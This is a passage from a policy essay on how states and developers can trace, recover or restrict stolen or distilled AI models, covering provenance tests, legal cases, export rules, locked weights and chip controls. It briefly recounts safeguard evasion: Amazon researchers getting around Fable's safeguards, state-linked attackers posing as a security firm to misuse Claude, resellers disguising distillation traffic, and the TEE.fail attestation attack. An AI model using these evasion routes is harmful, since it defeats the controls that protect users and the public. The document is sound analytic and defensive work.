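Planted triggers work more like a secret password. In *FPEdit* (2025), researchers edited a small number of weights so that a model would give a fixed, unexpected answer to certain ordinary-looking questions. An inspector can later put those questions to a suspect model over the internet. Between 95 and 100 per cent of the planted answers survived further training. Merging the model with a clean one removed more of them, and fewer survived as the clean model's share grew. An older method, which used rare word fragments as triggers, survived every blend the researchers tried, but a suspicious host could filter out such odd questions more easily.

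*EverTracer* (2025) describes a subtler approach, in which the developer trains the model on some ordinary text and later checks whether a suspect model predicts that text unusually well. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) that a developer may not need to plant anything. Models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from the beginning. If the developer shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model would match that pattern only by chance. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and for all but six, the chance of an unrelated model matching the pattern as closely was around one in 100 million or less.

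Such low error rates matter if a state wants to search for descendants of a stolen model. Suppose a website hosts two million models, 100 of which descend from the stolen one, and a test detects all 100 but also wrongly flags one unrelated model in 1,000. It would flag about 2,000 unrelated models, so fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged models would be descendants. At one false alarm in 100 million, it would probably flag no unrelated models. Unless its error rate is extremely low, the test is much better for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search.

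A perfect match shows that one model descends from another, but not whether the holder started from a stolen copy or a licensed one. A developer could plant different triggers in each exported copy so that it could trace a leaked model to a customer. But the developer would have to reveal some triggers to prove this in court, and other holders could then train the model to stop responding to them. To compare weights, the developer would have to let a foreign inspector examine the original, and a government trying to contain a dangerous model might forbid that.

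### Why distillation breaks the chain

All these tests check for something a model inherited with its weights or memorised in training. A developer who distils a model never has its weights, and the new model may have started from its own random weights. A test for shared weights will then correctly find that the two models' weights are unrelated.

The original developer can sometimes leave a trace in other models trained on its model's answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, watermarked a model's answers by giving them a slight statistical preference for certain words. They could detect that a second model had trained on those answers even when only 5 per cent of its training text carried the watermark. But AI-written text is widespread online, so a developer's model might pick up the watermark even if the developer never used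 the original model.

American law gives the original developer fairly little help against distillation. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possible claims in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Copyright law doesn't fit because a distiller doesn't copy the model's software, and nobody owns the copyright in purely AI-written answers. Patent law doesn't fit either. A trade-secret claim is weak because the model gives similar answers to anyone with an account. Distillation usually breaks the developer's terms of service, but since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, this alone is generally not a crime under the federal computer-fraud law.

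Sokhansanj thinks the developer has a better case when the distiller used fake accounts or false identities to get around a block. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The evidence in such a case comes from account records, and the new model's weights may not matter.

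The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would provide for sanctions over distillation campaigns. It would not make a distilled model stolen property or remove copies from the people using it. Sokhansanj expects sanctions to work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

He also questions how much distillation contributes. DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models, yet it accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic reported, compared with 13 million for MiniMax. This is only suggestive, since a few well-chosen questions might be more useful than millions of ordinary ones, and DeepSeek may have used accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

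A general ban on distilled models would also affect American companies. If every country banned models distilled from its own, there might be few left to use. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

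### Genetic data and the fund that replaced tracing

Governments have already faced this problem with another kind of file, the DNA sequence. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on genetic resources, a company that wants to study a plant from Brazil may need Brazil's permission and has to agree on how to share any profits. This works well enough for plants. But scientists routinely sequence an organism's DNA and post the result in public databases, where a company in another country can download it and develop a drug without handling the plant.

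Some countries wanted to trace each sequence to its origin and claim a share of any benefits from its use. But a product can draw on thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and researchers constantly copy and combine them. In December 2022, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parent treaty, accepted that tracking all this data was "not practical" and agreed to create a shared fund instead.

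Under the rules that parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2024, large companies in industries that depend on genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. A company doesn't have to work out which sequences it used or where they came from. At least half of the money should go to the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities.

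A similar levy on AI companies could compensate developers whose models others had copied or distilled, without requiring proof that one model was derived from another. But it would not take a dangerous model out of use, because everyone who paid could keep running it.

The genetic fund has also struggled to collect money. It opened in February 2025, and supporters hoped it might raise up to $1 billion a year. Companies don't have to pay unless their own government makes them, and for months no company paid. The first contribution was $1,000, from a small company called TierraViva AI.

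## Pressure on the people and companies who hold the asset

A government that can't remove a file from a foreign server may still be able to pressure whoever put it there. If the man running the California file abroad owns a house in San Diego, an American court may be able to take the house. If his company sells software to American customers, the court can stop the sales. Either step gives him a reason to delete the file, though he might only claim to have deleted it.

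China used this kind of pressure in 2026 to make Meta give up Manus, a company that makes an AI agent.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched the agent in March 2025, and Chinese commentators called it the country's next DeepSeek. A month later, the American firm Benchmark invested $75 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026). That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, reportedly without Beijing's approval. It also laid off its employees in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

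Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion and said Manus would close its operations in China. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In January, the Ministry of Commerce said it would help check whether the deal complied with China's rules on exporting technology and investing abroad.

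In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men lived in Singapore but travelled to the meeting. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

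On 27 April, the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the sale. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The law firm O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that China had never before used its foreign investment security rules to reverse a deal that had already closed.

Meta did not contest the order, according to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that from the start of June Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) put the planned price at $2 billion, with Tencent and two other early investors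 taking part.

In August, Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told employees he expected to return to Singapore. Nobody seems to have confirmed publicly that the ban ended. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the founders were running Manus as an independent company by early September. That was a little over eight months after Meta bought it.

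### Whose company it was

Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It did not explain its reasoning in public, but the obvious argument is that an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China had no authority over the sale.

Beijing treated the deal as a foreign purchase of a Chinese business. Its 2021 rules cover direct and indirect foreign investment that may affect national security, and the NDRC can review a deal that nobody has reported to it. O'Melveny's lawyers note that the order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company, which they read as a sign that officials were focusing on the people and technology rather than the Singapore registration.

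The choice of law also mattered. The Ministry of Commerce had talked in January about export controls and data transfers, but according to O'Melveny, those rules don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. Competition law does, but unlike the investment rules, it would have required the regulator to have evidence of harm to competition and to publish its reasoning.

No court has decided which side was right, and Beijing never had to go to one in Singapore, because the founders were in China and Meta had revenue at stake there. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but advertisers based in China brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, roughly a ninth of its revenue. Neither side has said how much that income or the travel ban affected Meta's decision.

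### What China got back and what it may not have

China got an American company to give up a business with Chinese founders and technology, and gained influence over what the business does next. In October, Manus raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent among the others. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), Manus had been considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong share listing in 2027 or later. Nobody has announced such a venture, so it is unclear where the company will be legally based or where most of its engineers will work.

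It is also unclear what stayed with Meta. Meta had owned Manus for five months before it cut the connection, and O'Melveny's lawyers wrote in early May that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. When Meta told its employees in a memo to stop using Manus, it also told them to move their Manus projects onto Meta's own systems. Meta then put more effort into its own agent, which became an app called Muse. Meta has thousands of engineers who could build an agent, so this doesn't show that it copied anything. But some of them had worked alongside the Manus team, and a government order can't remove what they learned.

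Manus announced only one deletion, of some users' data from the period after Meta bought the company. Cheng (2026) reported in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* that users could back up the data on 23 August and restore it on the 25th. Neither company has said anything about deleting Manus's code from Meta's computers.

Manus was a strategic asset, but Beijing did not show that it was dangerous. It does tasks such as market research and coding, and when it launched it ran partly on Claude, an American model. Much of its value lay in the software around other companies' models and in the people who wrote that software. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep a promising company out of American hands, it succeeded. But it would have no way of knowing whether it had stopped Meta from using a dangerous capability, if that had been its goal.

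### A radio maker and a judge in Chicago

Courts can put similar pressure on a company that copies a competitor's files. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, was struggling to develop a digital model when it hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia. Before leaving, the engineers downloaded thousands of Motorola's files, including source code, and Hytera used them to build radios that worked almost exactly like Motorola's. It was selling the radios by 2010.

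Motorola sued Hytera in Chicago in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it $765 million, which the trial judge later cut to $544 million. In July 2024, the federal appeals court upheld $407 million for stolen trade secrets. This amount covered Hytera's profits from worldwide sales because, the court reasoned, Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. The court sent the remaining $136 million, for copyright infringement, back for recalculation because Motorola had not shown that American copyright law applied to the foreign sales.

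The strongest order in the case came from a side dispute. In 2022, Hytera asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its newer radios did not use Motorola's secrets. The Chicago judge told Hytera to stop pursuing that lawsuit, and Hytera was slow to obey. On 2 April 2024, the judge banned Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day until it complied. Within days, Hytera moved to withdraw the Shenzhen lawsuit. The appeals court suspended the ban and the fine on 16 April.

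An American judge thus took about two weeks to change what a company did in a Chinese court, without China's help. She could do it because Hytera wanted to keep its customers in the United States. But she had ordered it to withdraw a lawsuit, and anyone could check whether it had done so. By then Hytera had held Motorola's code for about sixteen years, and the two companies were still arguing over whether Hytera's newer radios contained any of it.

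Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal Motorola's secrets. The case succeeded in compensating Motorola, but it would have started far too late to help a state worried about a dangerous model.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to train facial recognition software without properly asking them. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and any models it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

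These orders are useful precedents for stolen weights because they cover both the data and what a company made from it. In a 2023 case about false facial recognition matches in its shops, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete any of its facial images they held and any models made from those images.

The FTC usually relies on a sworn statement that the company has complied, later reports, and the threat of fines that now exceed $50,000 per violation. It doesn't search the company's servers for leftover copies. This is probably enough for an American company with a legal department, because employees can report a false statement and an executive who signs one risks prison. The risk is much smaller for an executive in a country that won't extradite him.

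The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica was valid, but the company had collapsed and hardly anyone was left to carry it out. The political consultancy had used personal data from tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2019, the FTC ordered it to delete the data and anything derived from it, but the company had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never answered the complaint.

Before its settlement, Everalbum had closed its photo app and become Paravision, which sold facial recognition and said its latest models did not use the app's data. The company lost the older models but kept the engineers who had learned to build them.

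### The executive who sold hacking tools

Criminal law puts the most pressure on people who live in the country whose secrets they sell. Peter Williams, an Australian living in Washington, ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that made hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, he took at least eight of the company's tools or components and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency and paid him about $1.3 million. L3Harris estimated its losses at $35 million.

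Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the Treasury Department sanctioned the broker Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates. The sanctions froze anything they owned in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. American marshals could not arrest Zelenyuk because he was in Russia.

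None of this got the tools back. The Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold them to at least one unauthorised user. According to prosecutors, Williams had noticed that a South Korean broker had code he had written, and he kept selling.

The tools may have spread further. In March 2026, Google described an iPhone hacking kit that suspected Russian spies had used against Ukrainians and that criminals in China later used. Two former Trenchant employees told TechCrunch that they recognised parts of it as the company's work. Their account is weaker evidence than a court finding, and it doesn't prove that those parts left through Williams. But there is no sign that anyone contained the tools he sold.

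Once Apple or another software maker learns which flaw a hacking tool exploits, it can fix the flaw, and the tool stops working on updated devices. This partial remedy would not exist for model weights.

The prison sentence may still discourage other insiders, who will know that Williams gave up a senior job and his freedom for $1.3 million. The main effect on the broker is that some banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and foreign suppliers will now refuse to deal with it.

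### Blacklisting a whole company

A government can also put pressure on a company without bringing criminal charges. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Anyone who wants to supply them with American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needs a licence from BIS. Sanctions also cut off ordinary business, including most payments in dollars.

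In January 2025, BIS added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to the Entity List, saying that Zhipu's work helped to modernise China's military. A year later, Zhipu went public in Hong Kong and said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. Being on the Entity List may have raised Zhipu's costs and slowed it down, though this is hard to measure from outside. It did not stop Zhipu from releasing competitive models or raising money.

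Zhipu had Chinese customers, Chinese investors and a Chinese chip supplier, so it could manage without American ones. BIS also had not offered to remove it from the list in return for anything specific. By contrast, regulators told Manus that its operations would not suffer once it separated from Meta, according to now 財經's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, which cited the Financial Times. A company has more reason to give in when it knows what will end the pressure.

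If BIS listed a company that held a stolen model, it could promise to remove the company from the list once inspectors had seen the company delete the file. But BIS could not rule out a hidden copy.

### Resold access to American models

Some of the people the US government would like to pressure sell access to a model without holding a copy of it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 its terms have also excluded foreign companies with majority Chinese ownership. Chinese resellers get around this by opening accounts elsewhere and passing their customers' questions through them, often charging a discounted price. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one such network had controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, and had mixed distillation attempts with ordinary customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect.

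Anthropic can close an account in seconds, but the reseller can open another, so the proposed remedies try to make new accounts harder to open. Developers could check customers' identities more thoroughly and warn one another about suspicious accounts and payment cards. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. A similar rule could cover access to models. Congress could also sanction the resellers, as the House bill on AI model theft would sanction those behind distillation campaigns.

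Identity checks would probably stop casual resellers, but a large network can pay real people in other countries to open accounts for it. The checks would also require honest customers to hand over their documents. Sanctions would do little to a small trader who takes payment in yuan and can change the name of his shop overnight. They might matter more to the foreign payment and hosting companies he relies on, because those companies have other customers to lose.

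### When a holder gives in

The Manus and Hytera cases involved companies that had valuable business in the country applying the pressure. Williams lived in the country that brought the pressure in that case. Xiao and Ji had gone back to the country pressuring them, so it could restrict their freedom to travel. A state can use a holder's property, staff, relatives or customers as leverage, but only if at least one of these is within its power and the holder values it more than the asset.

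That is enough when everybody can see whether the holder has obeyed. Meta could not secretly go on owning Manus. A company can secretly keep a copy of a model, so what matters is the chance of getting caught. Suppose that

- V is what the hidden copy is worth to the company,
- L is what the company would lose if somebody found it, and
- q is the chance that somebody does.

A company that cares only about money will delete the copy if

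qL > V.

If the copy is worth $50 million to a company and getting caught with it would cost $2 billion, the company does better by deleting it only if the chance of discovery is above 2.5 per cent. The chance might well be higher than that at a large company, where dozens of employees may know about the copy and any of them could talk, but it might not be for a three-person group that keeps the file on one drive.

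By the same calculation, an army or an intelligence agency is hard to pressure. V may be enormous, and the government that owns the copy will protect the people who hold it, so L is small for them personally.

Pressure can also come too late. Beijing took three months to summon the founders and another month to order the sale undone. A sale can still be reversed after that long, but stolen weights can spread within days, and a sanctions office or a court rarely moves that quickly.

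### What the pressure costs

Xiao and Ji spent about five months under a travel ban, and no public report mentions charges against either of them. The ban appears to have served partly to force their company to act. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, counted about 136,000 Chinese court verdicts imposing such bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. Those banned include people in ordinary legal disputes, and many learn of a ban only when they try to leave.

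Since 15 September 2026, Chinese regulations have explicitly let officials stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology export or import rules, if the violation endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the regulations were not aimed at people with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But an engineer can't easily tell in advance what officials will consider a danger to technological security. Beijing had reportedly already stopped some senior AI engineers from going abroad.

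Pressure through relatives is worse, because they may have done nothing. In 2018, China stopped Victor and Cynthia Liu, two young Americans, from going home after a visit. Their father was a former bank executive wanted for fraud, and the siblings said officials were using them to make him return. They were unable to leave for more than three years, and as far as is publicly known, their father never went back.

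A government bound by its own courts has fewer of these options. An American judge can generally take away someone's passport only after prosecutors have charged that person, so the United States is slower than China to apply this kind of pressure. A foreign founder summoned to Washington also has less reason to stay away.

The founders of Manus went to Beijing when officials called. The next founders in their position may decline, or may leave China before they have built anything that Beijing would want to keep. O'Melveny's lawyers expect the order to discourage foreign deals with AI companies of Chinese origin wherever they are now based, which would give founders who want foreign money a reason to start abroad. There is still little evidence that people are leaving earlier. An employee of a Beijing immigration agency, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, advises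 clients that "the earlier the better", but she was talking about emigration in general and has a commercial interest in encouraging it.

Manus, however, was reportedly valued at $4 billion in the October funding round, about twice what Meta had paid, so a founder could conclude that a company can give in to Beijing and survive, or even profit. But the investors who led that round were mostly firms with long experience in China, and a start-up that needed American money might not do as well.

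Pressure could also make things worse when the asset is a set of model weights. Someone who expects to lose both the file and his business may post the file online, out of spite or to make the case against him look pointless. The state would then have to pursue thousands of holders instead of one. A prosecutor who has found the only foreign copy therefore has a good reason to offer its holder something for giving it up quietly, even if the holder deserves prison.

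## Control that lasts after export: hosted access, locked weights and chips

The California developer could have avoided most of its trouble by keeping its model at home and offering foreign customers only hosted access, which it could have cut off at any time. Alternatively, it could have sent the weights abroad in a form that only approved machines could read. Once someone else has a readable copy, neither option works. The state can then only limit how widely the holder can use the model, and repair some of the weaknesses the model could help to attack.

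### How the United States switched off two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

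At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality. That day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both models off for everyone.

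Restoring access to the models took longer. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

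None of the recoveries of antiquities, uranium or missiles worked on this scale at this speed. Manhattan prosecutors got a single object, Python's bowl, out of the Met in a day, whereas Anthropic withdrew a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic disagreed with the order but had to comply because American officials could punish it, and it could act quickly because the weights were on servers it controlled. The procedure was also short, since no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to, according to S&P Global's (2026) report of what Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee.

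The order was also very blunt. Americans lost both models because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners, and companies that had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws had to stop. A developer that had already verified its customers could have cut off only some of them. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, more gradually, starting with vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

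The withdrawal probably did not make anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, concludes that the order did little for national security while GPT-5.5 stayed available. This conclusion is convincing for the flaws in the Amazon report but less so for Mythos. Cody notes that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that an earlier version of Mythos succeeded more often.

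Hosted access also lets the developer see what people do with the model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm running authorised tests, but Anthropic noticed the campaign and closed their accounts. It could not have cut off their access if they had been running stolen weights on their own servers.

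### Whether access counts as an export

Lutnick's order was based on the assumption that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export, although the user only sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights never move.

BIS had previously taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, as Mayer Brown points out. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS had no such power.

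The government's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can't easily read. Sharing controlled source code with a foreigner in the United States counts as a deemed export, but sharing object code does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access one.

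The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, treating a single answer from a model as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. Under this theory, a working design for a missile part would be an export whether an engineer or a model wrote it. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and named no such item.

The critics' reading of the rules as they stood is better than the government's, but the government's position makes more sense as policy, because someone who wants to break into a power station needs the model's answers, not the weights themselves. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government lifted it a week later, so a judge may never need to decide whose reading is correct. In an emergency, this uncertainty matters less if the developer obeys first and leaves the argument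 to others, as Anthropic did, than if it refuses.

### Sending weights abroad under lock

Some customers don't want hosted access. A foreign government may insist that its data stay in the country, and after June 2026 it may also worry that the US government could suddenly cut off its access to the model. A developer could meet the first concern by putting the weights in a data centre in that country while keeping control of the decryption key.

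1. The developer encrypts the file before sending it. Anyone who copies the encrypted file gets four terabytes of meaningless data.
2. When a server in the foreign data centre starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. A key server in California checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against a list of approved software.
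4. If both match, the key server sends the decryption key, wrapped in a second layer of encryption that only that machine can remove.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that the data centre's own administrators can't read. Customers send in questions and get answers back.
6. The key expires after, say, 24 hours. The approved software then erases the key and the decrypted weights, and the machine has to pass the checks again.

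To revoke access, the developer tells the key server to refuse the next request. With a 24-hour key, the model stops within a day, and after 12 hours on average. A one-hour key would stop it sooner, but any internet fault lasting more than an hour would cut off honest customers. The software also needs a clock that the host can't tamper with, or the host could keep using an old key by setting the time back.

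Much of this technology is already sold as confidential computing. Nvidia has built it into its leading data-centre chips since the H100, announced in 2022. In 2025, Google announced that it would use the version in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to protect Gemini models running in customers' own data centres.

It is unclear whether the lock would hold against a government. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. Confidential computing for weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which someone still has to design and build, ranked eighth. Banks already use sealed modules that erase their contents if anyone opens them, but these protect keys of a few hundred bytes. A module for weights would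 have to hold terabytes and feed them to AI chips at thousands of gigabytes per second.

The biggest weakness is that the host has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they placed a probe between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an ordinary machine look like an approved one, so the key server in step 4 would send it the decryption key. The researchers also showed that the attack could undermine attestation for Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks. Leaving out such attacks is reasonable for a company renting a server from Microsoft, but not for a developer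 whose host might want the weights.

Some attacks don't require touching the hardware. The approved software may have a bug that leaks the weights, or someone at the developer may approve a malicious version. A host can also distil the model from its answers without unlocking the weights.

The lock has to hold everywhere for as long as the weights matter. Suppose a developer puts the same model in ten foreign data centres, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance that at least one loses them is

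1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%.

After that, revocation has no effect on the stolen copy, because the copy no longer needs a key. The developer would do better to send its newest models to two or three well-guarded sites than to ten.

Large American-backed data centres in the Gulf are the obvious place to use such locks. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and several partners are building a data centre called Stargate UAE. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each could buy up to 35,000 if it met security and reporting requirements. The public terms mostly cover how to prevent chips from being diverted and who operates the data centres. They don't seem to settle who would hold the keys to an American model running there,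 or what would happen to the weights if relations broke down. The abandoned American rule of 2025 did specify how foreign hosts should store weights.

A host government might resist such terms because it would be paying for a data centre whose most valuable contents another country could disable. It might accept them if it otherwise had no access to the best models, but it would also have a reason to build its own models or use Chinese open-weight ones.

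### What one server can do

If the lock fails or never existed, the holder still needs chips to run the model. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Chips are physical, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. To run at normal speed, it has to fit in the chips' memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128, enough to hold the weights and leave 128 for the conversations in progress. The California model has twice as many weights at two bytes each and would need four such servers, but a holder who compressed it to half a byte per weight could fit it on one.

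The table shows how many chips different users would need if one server could handle 100 conversations at once. The figure of 100 is a round number for illustration, and the real figure depends on the model and the length of the conversations.

| Use | Conversations at once | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person asking questions | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| A criminal group running 1,000 AI agents | 1,000 | 10 | 80 |
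| A public service with 10 million users, 1 in 100 active at a time | 100,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

At $3 an hour per chip, the first user could rent a server for a weekend for about $1,150, while the public service would pay about $210 million a year. So denying chips can keep a company or an army from using a stolen model at scale, but it will rarely stop one person who needs a few dangerous answers.

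That person may not need AI chips. In early 2025, a hobbyist ran DeepSeek's R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, on about $6,000 worth of ordinary computer parts with 768 gigabytes of standard memory. It produced only a few words per second, which is too slow for a business but fast enough for someone who can spend a month designing a weapon.

### Closing the rental market

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop such rentals.

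A data centre abroad now needs a licence for its advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS attached the requirement to the chips, which physically cross borders, so it doesn't have to argue that renting them is an export.

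BIS had already confirmed in May that its older licence rule for buying chips applies to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Some sales to China itself are legal, under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026. For any given chip, a supplier may ship to China and Macau no more than half the number it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its remote users.

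These rules work much better on a large company with a known address than on a thief. A criminal group has no headquarters to look up, and someone who rents one server through a shell company probably isn't buying "significant" computing power. To catch that customer, the data centre's operator would have to notice what the server was running.

Smuggling also weakens the rules. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025, after it smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough for over 600 of the servers in the example.

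### How long chip limits help

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that limits on chips, advanced memory and the networks that link them can delay China's progress and raise its costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), however, argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, which need less computing power, and that the controls did not stop DeepSeek. But it accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have.

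The two positions are closer than they sound. Chatham House's objection is serious if the aim is to keep China permanently behind, but a delay is enough if the aim is to keep a stolen model from being widely used for the few months before open models catch up. Falling costs also help the holder of a stolen file less than one might expect. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years, but much of that drop came from newer, smaller models that did the same work, which made the old model obsolete without making it much cheaper to run.

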